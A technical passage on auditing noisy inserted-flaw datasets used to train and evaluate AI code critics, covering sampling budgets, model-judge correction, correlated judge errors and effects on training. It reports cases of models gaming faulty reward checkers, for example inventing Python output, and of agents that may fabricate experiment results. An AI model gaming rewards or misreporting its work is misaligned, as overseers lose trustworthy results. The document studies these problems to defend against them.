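Proving an edit harmless can take the longest, but many harmless edits are easy to recognise. In Schuler and Zeller's study, the program with the highest share of equivalent mutants (70%) had the second-lowest average time, while the one with the lowest share (25%) had the highest.

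### A budget for 300 flaws

Suppose two auditors each judge 300 flaws, at an invented rate of $100 an hour.

| Minutes per reading | Hours in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | $15,000 |
| 30 | 300 | $30,000 |
| 50 | 500 | $50,000 |

These figures cover only the first verdicts. Adding 60 decoys raises the hours by a fifth. If the auditors disagree about 6% of the flaws and discuss each of those for half an hour, that adds 18 hours. At 15 minutes per reading, the total is about 200 hours, not counting any training or work by a senior judge.

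Setting up the programs can take longer than reading them. Suppose it takes an hour to get each program running, and each of the two readings takes 15 minutes. Auditing several flaws in one program saves set-up time, but the verdicts may not be independent. If the correlation between verdicts in the same program is ρ, *n* flaws with *m* per program provide as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent flaws. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2.

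| Flaws per program | Programs | Hours | Equivalent number of independent flaws | Hours per independent flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 450 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 250 | 214 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 180 | 107 | 1.7 |

Two or three flaws per program is the best value here. With quick set-up or a higher correlation, one would be better.

Reading each flaw twice also limits the sample size, since the same 600 readings can cover 300 flaws twice or 600 flaws once. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes that auditors make consistently. The next table compares the two plans when 5% of the pool is not genuine. The typical error combines sampling error and the bias from auditors' mistakes, without the correction described earlier.

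| Auditors | 600 flaws read once | 300 flaws read twice and discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Error-prone | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

Working alone, the careful auditors recognise 95% of the non-genuine flaws and 99.5% of the genuine ones, rising to 99% and 99.9% after discussion. The error-prone auditors recognise 80% and 97% alone, and 90% and 99% after discussion. With careful auditors, a second reading helps less than auditing more flaws. With error-prone ones, it removes most of a bias that extra sampling would not reduce. If the team knew the error-prone auditors' error rates exactly and corrected for them, single readings would again give a slightly smaller error (1.3 points against 1.5), but teams rarely know those rates that well.

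As a compromise, a team can have 450 flaws read once and use the other 150 readings for the deeper second look described earlier.

A time limit makes the budget predictable, but it can bias the estimated noise rate. Suppose 20 of 400 sampled flaws are not genuine, and auditors get 15 minutes for each flaw. They settle 361 of the 380 genuine flaws but only 10 of the 20 others. If the team drops the 29 unresolved flaws, it reports a noise rate of 10 / 371, or 2.7%, when the true rate in the sample is 5%. If genuine flaws took longer to settle than the others, the estimate would be too high.

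Counting the 29 unresolved flaws as undecidable gives a wide range, from 2.5% to 9.8%. The team can narrow it without long audits of all 29 by choosing 10 at random and lifting the time limit for those. If 3 of the 10 turn out not to be genuine, about 8.7 of the 29 probably aren't, and the estimate becomes (10 + 8.7) / 400, or 4.7%.

### Machines that read, and machines that run the code

Models can now check every flaw in a pool for less than experts charge to check a sample. The cheapest method is to have them read and vote. *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product descriptions with machine-made labels, used several models as judges, at a reported cost of $290.50 for 12,726 products. Experts then settled the 1,416 cases in which the judges disagreed with the original label, and a stratified audit covered the labels the judges had accepted.

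Programming tasks take more reading. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models look for mistakes in 50 bioinformatics tasks, each with instructions, a reference solution and a scoring script. The search cost under $15 and took less than 12 minutes. Together, the models exactly identified 20 of the 24 problems experts had already found, while the best single model identified 13.

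The models also raised many objections that did not match the experts' list. Tu and colleagues sorted through 272 of these by hand in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates, which covered five separate problems. The models caught some flaws that the expert review had missed. In one task, the reference solution silently removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged this.

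Agents that run code provide stronger evidence. Zhang and Chen used them on all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, an agent rebuilt the old version of the program and studied the fix to work out what the vulnerability might be. It then wrote an input to trigger it, tested the input, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Once an input worked, the agent ran it on both the old and fixed versions and saved everything needed to repeat the experiment.

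In one case, a fix to the compression library zstd had changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable. The agent's first test program contained a copy of the faulty operation, so the memory checker reported an error in the test instead of the library, and the agent discarded the result. It later found an input that made the unfixed library itself write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version stopped with an error message. The faulty write was in one of the four functions, so the agent confirmed that function's label and rejected the other three.

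Zhang and Chen did not let an agent reject a label merely because its attacks had failed. It had to pass seven checks:

1. It kept a script that repeats the run, along with the exit codes and full logs.
2. It showed that the labelled function ran.
3. It saved an input designed to trigger the suspected problem.
4. It used a detection method that could have noticed this kind of failure.
5. It recorded which inputs and entry points it had tried, and why it stopped.
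6. It compared the code with the complete original function.
7. It showed that the disputed line or operation ran.

The agent also had to use the source code to explain why the label was wrong, for example because an existing check already blocked the dangerous input. These rules would also work for inserted flaws. A test that never reaches the altered line can't show whether the edit is harmless.

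| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The strict rules left 8,520 functions unresolved. If the agents' decisions were all correct, between 19.0% and 42.8% of the labels would be wrong, depending on how many of the unresolved functions are mislabeled. A few hundred expert verdicts would help most on these functions. If experts judged 300 of them at random and rejected 40%, the unresolved group would add 9.5 points to the 19.0%, give or take 1.3. This assumes that people can settle cases the agents could not. Experts would also need to check a sample of the cases the agents did decide, as Zhang and Chen did, because agents make mistakes. Each decision came from a single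 run, so nobody knows how often a second run would reach a different one.

The work took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total, or $1.67 per function. Two people spending 15 minutes each on every function would have needed nearly 18,000 hours in total. Inserted flaws should be cheaper to test, since the team already has both versions of the program and doesn't need to reconstruct old software.

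The table applies these prices to a pool of 10,000 flaws. The tasks differ a lot, so only the rough sizes matter.

| Method | Cost per item | Cost for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models vote on product labels (*SynthAVE*) | $0.02 | $230 |
| Five models read a programming task (Tu and colleagues) | $0.29 | $2,900 |
| An agent builds and runs experiments (Zhang and Chen) | $1.67 | $16,700 |
| Two people read for 15 minutes each, at $100 an hour | $50 | $500,000 |

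An agent can also misreport its own experiments. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to prove suspected bugs, and warns that the model may invent results or trigger a failure under unrealistic settings. A separate agent therefore repeats each test in a fresh environment and uses only the results it observes there. In an audit of inserted flaws, an ordinary script can do this by running the witness on both versions and comparing the results.

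### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert verdicts

The share of flaws that a model rejects is not a reliable estimate of the noise rate, however many flaws it checks. Two-phase sampling corrects for the model's errors. A cheap model labels the whole pool, and experts label a random sample of it. The team then uses the expert labels to estimate how far off the model is and adjusts its total.

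Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method. For a simple rate, their formula is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. It can be written as

estimated noise rate = e + λ · (J − j)

Here *e* is the share of the sample that the experts reject, *j* is the share of the same sample that the judge rejects, and *J* is the share of the whole pool that the judge rejects. In the basic method, λ is 1.

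Suppose a model judges 10,000 flaws and rejects 700 (7%). Experts judge a random 300 of them and reject 15 (5%). The model rejected 18 of those 300 (6%). The estimated expert rejection rate for all 10,000 is 5% + (7% − 6%), or 6%. The method raises the experts' figure because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of model-rejected flaws than the full pool.

The standard error is

√( variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N )

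where *n* is the number of expert verdicts, *N* is the number of flaws that the judge labelled, and each difference is the judge's verdict minus the experts' (with 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise). In the example, the judge rejects 12 of the 15 flaws that the experts reject, plus 6 others, so they disagree on 9 of the 300. The standard error is 1.03 points, compared with 1.26 for the experts' verdicts alone. The 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 8.0%. Experts working alone would need about 450 flaws for the same precision.

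This interval has the same weakness near zero as the simple interval for a proportion. If the judge and the experts happen to agree on all 300 flaws, the first term is zero and the interval becomes far too narrow.

Using a poor judge can give a worse estimate than using no judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this by choosing the judge's weight, λ, from the data, so that an uninformative judge gets a weight near zero. The table shows the effect for 300 expert verdicts, a pool of 10,000 and a true noise rate of 5%.

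| Non-genuine flaws the judge recognises | Genuine flaws the judge recognises | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Expert verdicts needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | No judge | 1.26 points | 1.26 points | 300 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.94 points | 1.19 points | 335 |
| 80% | 97% | 1.16 points | 0.95 points | 525 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.67 points | 0.62 points | 1,240 |

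Only a very accurate judge saves much expert work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using expert labels to correct its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. In an audit, the injector takes the place of the evaluated model. If 95% of its flaws are genuine, a judge must be right more than 95% of the time to beat this limit. A judge that accepts every flaw would be right 95% of the time but would save no expert work.

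Lee and colleagues similarly concluded that correcting for a judge's error rates gives a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone for only some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true rate.

The judge must also cost less than the expert verdicts it saves. The middle judge in the table saves about 225 verdicts, or $11,000 at $50 each. That is enough to justify $2,900 for five models that read the code, but not $16,700 for agents that run it. The best judge would save enough to justify either price. The team can also use the agents on only part of the pool. Having them judge a random 3,000 flaws would cost about $5,000 and, with the accuracy in the last row, would still give the same precision as about 1,030 expert verdicts.

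A team must not correct a judge with the same expert verdicts it used to build the judge. If the team keeps adjusting the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on 300 flaws, the judge will look more accurate on those flaws than on the rest of the pool. The simplest remedy is to use some expert verdicts for tuning and the others for the correction. For judges trained on expert verdicts, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a more efficient method that doesn't require setting aside a fixed share of them.

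Models can also direct experts to the most likely errors, as *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) did for two logic datasets, but the team still needs a random sample to estimate the noise rate.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) combined the two approaches. Its human auditors checked a random 293 of the 1,220 records that agents had labelled, plus the 25 records outside that sample in which an agent had expressed low confidence. Low-confidence records make up 11% of the audit but only 3% of the collection, so an estimate for the whole collection needs to be weighted. The auditors removed about 4% of the agents' labels and found that the agents had missed 16% of the labels they should have given.

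### When the machines share blind spots

A random sample checked by experts can correct a judge's bias whatever its cause, and Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the model that produced the verdicts. Agreement between models does not protect a team against bias in this way.

Suppose an injector changes `[0 for _ in range(n)]` to `[0] * n` and describes this harmless edit as a bug. A checker built on the same model may make the same mistake and accept the description. A critic trained on the result will learn to report such edits as bugs, and its reports will seem to confirm the flaw is genuine.

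Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a pool has 500 flaws that aren't genuine, and three judges each accept 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept about 4 of the 500. If the judges share a blind spot that covers 15% of these flaws, all three will accept at least 75.

Real models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make judges' errors more independent. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together, but no fixed rule it tested worked best in every case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with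 specialised judging models from two vendors. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing difficult cases from one to the other gained little.

Adding a different kind of check is more useful than getting another opinion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements into formal language, partly by putting in numbers and calculating the results. In one dataset, this numerical check flagged 41 translations labeled "correct", and experts found defects in all 41. A model that compared meanings had missed many of the defects found this way. In another dataset, 8 of 12 flagged statements were defective, and the other 4 were false alarms caused by how the team had adapted the checker.

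The team should also keep at least one check separate from the process that filters or repairs the flaws. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes practice websites for AI agents. A program tests and repairs these websites until their tasks seem possible. If the same program also measured success, a repair could pass without making the task possible, so the researchers checked a sample of 720 tasks with a separate program and by hand.

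Bad data can also make AI reviewers appear to have a blind spot. Most of the reviewers Mahmud tested seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the hardware bugs from one generator, until an audit of the simulations removed the designs that weren't faulty. If every reviewer misses a flaw, an expert should check whether the flaw is genuine before anyone concludes that the reviewers share a weakness.

Those flaws are easy to list, but flaws that every machine wrongly accepts look the same as genuine ones. Experts therefore have to judge a random sample of the flaws that passed every check, before seeing any model's verdict. A script can rerun the witnesses while the experts judge whether each failure breaks a real requirement and whether the description is true. If 9,000 flaws pass every check and experts find nothing wrong with a random 300 of them, up to about 90 of the 9,000 could still be bad, at 95%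 confidence.

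## Using the estimate when training and testing critics

A team usually tests a critic by counting how many inserted flaws its critiques match. Noise distorts this count, because a critic can't catch a flaw that doesn't exist but may still get credit for repeating a false reference description. Let *p* be the noise rate, *c* the share of genuine flaws that the critic catches, and *f* the share of non-genuine flaws on which it gets credit. Then

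observed catch rate = (1 − p)·c + p·f

and the true catch rate is

c = (observed catch rate − p·f) / (1 − p)

Suppose a critic gets credit on 800 of 1,000 flaws and the noise rate is 9%, so 910 are genuine. If the critic never gets credit on the other 90, it has caught 800 of 910, or about 88%. If it gets credit on 20% of them, 18 of its 800 successes are false, and it has caught 782 of 910, or about 86%.

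A critic that found every genuine flaw and never repeated a false description would score 91% on this test. A score of 95% would be a bad sign, because at least 40 of the 950 successes would come from repeating false descriptions.

The audit's uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. If the 9% comes from 27 bad flaws in a sample of 300, the 95% interval for the noise rate runs from 6.3% to 12.8%. With *f* at zero, *c* could then be anywhere from 85% to 92%, not counting sampling error in the critic's measured score. Uncertainty about *f* matters less. A team can estimate *f* by running the critic on the 27 bad flaws. If the critic gets credit on 5 of them, *f* is probably between 8% and 37%, which puts *c* between 84% and 87% when the noise rate is held at 9%.

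It is often simpler to score the critic only on the sampled flaws that the auditors judged genuine. This needs neither *p* nor *f*, but with 273 flaws the margin of error is about 4 points. The team should correct any false descriptions of genuine flaws before scoring, or add the share of such flaws to *p*.

### When noise changes the ranking

If every critic has the same *f*, noise narrows the gaps between critics but doesn't change their order. The order can change when one critic agrees with false descriptions more readily than the others.

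| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine flaws caught | 84% | 80% |
| Non-genuine flaws credited | 10% | 70% |
| Observed catch rate with 3% noise | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Observed catch rate with 9% noise | 77.3% | 79.1% |

In the worst case, a noise rate of p can reverse a true lead of up to p / (1 − p), which is 3.1 points at 3% noise and 9.9 points at 9%.

Critics that make many claims are likely to have a high *f*. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more of the inserted ones. A critic built on the same model as the injector may also share the injector's misconceptions.

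A critic can even learn a dataset's errors, and then noise may not lower its score at all. Zhang and Chen saw something similar with five vulnerability detectors, models that classify a function as vulnerable or safe. They trained the detectors on the original labels of Big-Vul and DiverseVul, then scored them against the labels their agents had corrected. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged). F1 fell for all five detectors on both datasets, by 0.04 to 0.27 on Big-Vul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul.

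On Big-Vul, correcting the labels left the detector CodeT5's recall at 83% but lowered its precision from 94% to 48%. When Zhang and Chen left both the relabelled and the undecided functions out of the test, precision was 80%, largely because CodeT5 had fewer functions to flag correctly but still raised false alarms on the rest. Putting the relabelled functions back, marked as safe, lowered precision to 48%, because CodeT5 had flagged many of them and these flags now counted as false alarms instead of successes.

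The ranking also changed on Big-Vul, where a detector called DeepDFA moved from third place to first. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Zhang and Chen chose a new decision threshold for DeepDFA using corrected labels but kept the old thresholds for the two detectors it overtook, and because DeepDFA could not process every function in the test. The ranking on DiverseVul stayed the same.

### How a false flaw affects training

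Many models now learn by a method that samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the harmless edit to `[0] * n`, whose description wrongly says that all the positions share one mutable object. Two critiques make this false claim and get a reward of 1, while six correctly find no bug and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the false critiques each get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58. Training then makes the critic more likely to make the false claim. If none of the eight had made it, all the rewards would have been equal and the critic would have learned nothing from the edit.

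False flaws with nothing in common affect the critic in unrelated ways. But if many false flaws involve the same harmless edit, the critic can learn to report that edit wherever it appears, including in sound code.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They report that purely random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and *b* is the share of right answers it rejects. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 20%, the signal is half as strong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this theory, which predicts that learning stops when this multiplier reaches zero and reverses when it is negative.

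Errors with a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a checker with deliberate faults. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word to answers whose working was mostly sound, and they stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in the "python" case, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

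The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both, but gave worse results. A 2% noise rate therefore doesn't guarantee safe training if most of the bad flaws are alike. The comparison with inserted flaws isn't exact, though, because the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, while a false flaw affects only its own item and others like it.

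### What experiments with noisy data have found

Errors in a fixed dataset repeat every time a model sees the same item. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such errors matter when they occur naturally. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds. On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

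This result was near null even though many of the errors were real. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% were actually wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training did not make them more common. The models were small and the training was short, so a larger model might still learn to exploit weak tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a sudden drop in accuracy midway through training after its team added problems from sources with weak tests.

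*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is also fairly reassuring. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for all attempts at up to 15% of tasks kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors. But they drew new random errors on each pass through the data, whereas a false flaw causes the same error on every pass.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a larger effect when the wrong answers in the training data were mistakes the model tended to make. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training methods designed to tolerate noise did not recover the loss. In a second experiment, they corrected 372 of 600 database questions, and models trained on the uncorrected set were 5% to 12% less accurate.

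Most of this research is about models that solve problems, and there is less evidence on critics. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on untouched code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automatic ratings by GPT-4. The team suspected that disagreement among raters was the cause but did not test this. The critics could also have done worse because leaving out the tampered code removed most of the training data, or because many untouched answers contain no serious bug to learn from. The result favours training with reference bugs, but it doesn't show how many of them can be false before a critic gets worse.

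Rewards for critics can be noisy even when every label is right. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, rewarded models for correctly judging whether a mathematical solution was right. A guess has a 50% chance of success, so many critiques with bad reasoning earned the full reward. The critics improved when the team added a reward for critiques that led to a correct new solution. A critic trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions also judged more cases correctly (78.6%) than one trained on a random mix in which wrong solutions dominated (74.9%). A set of inserted flaws is even more lopsided if every item is supposed to contain a flaw, because a critic that always reports a problem is never marked wrong for doing so. Adding sound work to the training data counters this.

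Critics that score reasoning step by step often learn from labels with systematic errors. A common method labels a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this method can mislabel a wrong step as right when the model later corrects itself, or a right step as wrong when the model later makes a mistake. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled right after very few successful continuations act like wrong labels and harm training. A team can drop these borderline steps without expert review.

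Zhang and Chen also retrained their five detectors on corrected labels. Four of the five improved on each dataset when tested against corrected labels. The largest gain was CodeT5's on Big-Vul, from 0.61 to 0.70. But when they left the relabelled functions out of the Big-Vul test, four of the five retrained detectors did worse than the originals. CodeT5 found only 70% of the vulnerable functions, down from 83%, although it had become better at classifying harmless functions that were once mislabelled as vulnerable. On DiverseVul, four retrained detectors still did better than the originals in the same test. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

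A critic trained on genuine flaws can still miss the errors that models make on their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into arithmetic and Sudoku solutions, where a program could confirm each error, and trained small models to notice and fix them. On Sudoku, one model noticed 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of those that an ordinary version of the model made. Recognition also fell on the models' own errors in multiplication, in one case from 83% to 20%, even though the injector could reproduce at least 95% of those errors exactly. Differences in how the errors looked therefore don't fully explain the drop. CriticGPT had a milder form of the problem, as it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

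### Deciding what to do with the pool

Deleting the bad flaws that auditors find barely lowers the share of bad flaws in the pool. Suppose auditors find 15 bad flaws in a random 300 from a pool of 10,000. After the team deletes those 15, the 9,700 unreviewed flaws still contain about 485 bad ones, or 5%, and the overall rate falls only to 4.9%. The cleaned sample contains no known bad flaws, but that is not evidence that the unreviewed flaws are genuine.

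Zhang and Chen removed from their dataset the 36 decisions that their review of 581 had failed to support, but they did not review roughly 20,200 confirmed labels. If these resemble the sample, between about 470 and 1,900 of them are wrong, depending on how the undecided cases are counted.

A team can reasonably accept a pool if its noise is too low to change the conclusion. For a test, the team can check this by comparing p / (1 − p) with the gap between the critics. Noise of 3% could reverse a 2-point lead but not a 10-point one. Training has no comparable threshold, so the team should read the bad flaws and look for a pattern. If 6 of 300 sampled flaws are the same harmless edit, about 200 of the 10,000 probably are too, which may be enough for a critic to learn from.

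When an error recurs, the best response is usually to repair the automatic check that let it through. Zhu and Kang did this before their training experiments. They had reused a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematical problems, and found that 8 of 20 randomly chosen answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the old check had failed to recognise equivalent ones. They used a model to list every valid answer, added a second model to judge equivalence, and reviewed 100 results by hand. Whenever they found a mistake, they changed the judge's instructions and drew a new sample. The final 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

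Their repaired check removed 16.4% of the answers as right, far below the 40% found in the first sample. If only 16.4% of the answers were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have had unusually many right answers by chance, or the repaired check may have missed some.

A repair can also be purely mechanical. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) insert false conclusions into logical arguments and use a prover to reject any that still follow from the earlier steps. A similar check for mathematics could have caught the PRMBench item whose supposed error was a true identity. Critics trained on Chi and Wang's data got better at picking the best of eight solutions, but the study doesn't compare them with critics trained on unchecked insertions, so it can't show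 how much the check contributed.

After a repair, the team should apply the new check to the whole pool and draw a fresh sample. The old sample is no longer a fair test, because the team designed the repair around the mistakes found in it.

Dropping a bad stratum is quicker. In the earlier example of 8,000 flaws with 2% noise and 2,000 with 15%, removing the smaller stratum lowers the overall rate from 4.6% to 2%. But it also discards about 1,700 genuine flaws, perhaps including every flaw of a kind that tests can't detect. The team should also be sure that the stratum is worse, because three bad flaws in a sample of 20 could mean a noise rate anywhere from 5% to 36%.

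Test sets need stricter review than training data, where some noise is acceptable, but they can be much smaller. An audited random sample can serve as a test set once the team has removed the bad and undecided flaws and corrected any false descriptions. The team must keep the test flaws, and other flaws in the same programs, out of the training data. At the earlier price of $50 per flaw for two readings, a fully reviewed test set of 1,000 flaws would cost about $50,000, which may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many people will use.

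An estimate applies only to the pool it came from. The team needs a new audit if it changes the injector, the prompt, the source of programs, the automatic check or the critic in the difficulty filter. Changes in the models can matter even if the check stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that detected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. When the injector is learning, as in Wei and colleagues' self-play system, the team should audit samples from several stages of training and report the results for each stage separately.

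### What a published audit should state

Readers should be able to recalculate the noise rate and judge whether it applies to the data they are using. The example describes an invented audit in which two auditors reviewed each flaw.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A flaw is genuine if a permitted input makes the altered program break a requirement that the original meets. The audit form is in the appendix. |
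| Pool | 10,000 flaws in version 2 of the dataset, after all filters. One model inserted them, and each fails at least one test. |
| Sampling | A simple random sample of 300 from a frozen list, with the random seed |
| Counts | 279 genuine, 9 genuine but mislabelled, 9 not genuine, 3 undecided |
| Noise rate if the undecided flaws are genuine | 3.0% (95% Wilson interval 1.6% to 5.6%) |
| Noise rate if they are not | 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) |
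| Agreement before discussion | Both auditors accepted 282 flaws and both rejected 6. One alone rejected 5 and the other alone rejected 7. Kappa is 0.48, with undecided verdicts counted as rejections. |
| Checks on the auditors | After discussion, they rejected 57 of 60 harmless decoys and accepted 99 of 100 known genuine flaws. The noise rates above are uncorrected. |
| Action taken | The team removed the 12 bad or undecided flaws and corrected the 9 descriptions. It did not change the other 9,700 flaws. |

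For a stratified sample, the report should also give the size of each stratum, the counts within it and the weights. The team should publish the individual verdicts with their witnesses and reasons, so someone who prefers a stricter definition can apply it without repeating the audit.
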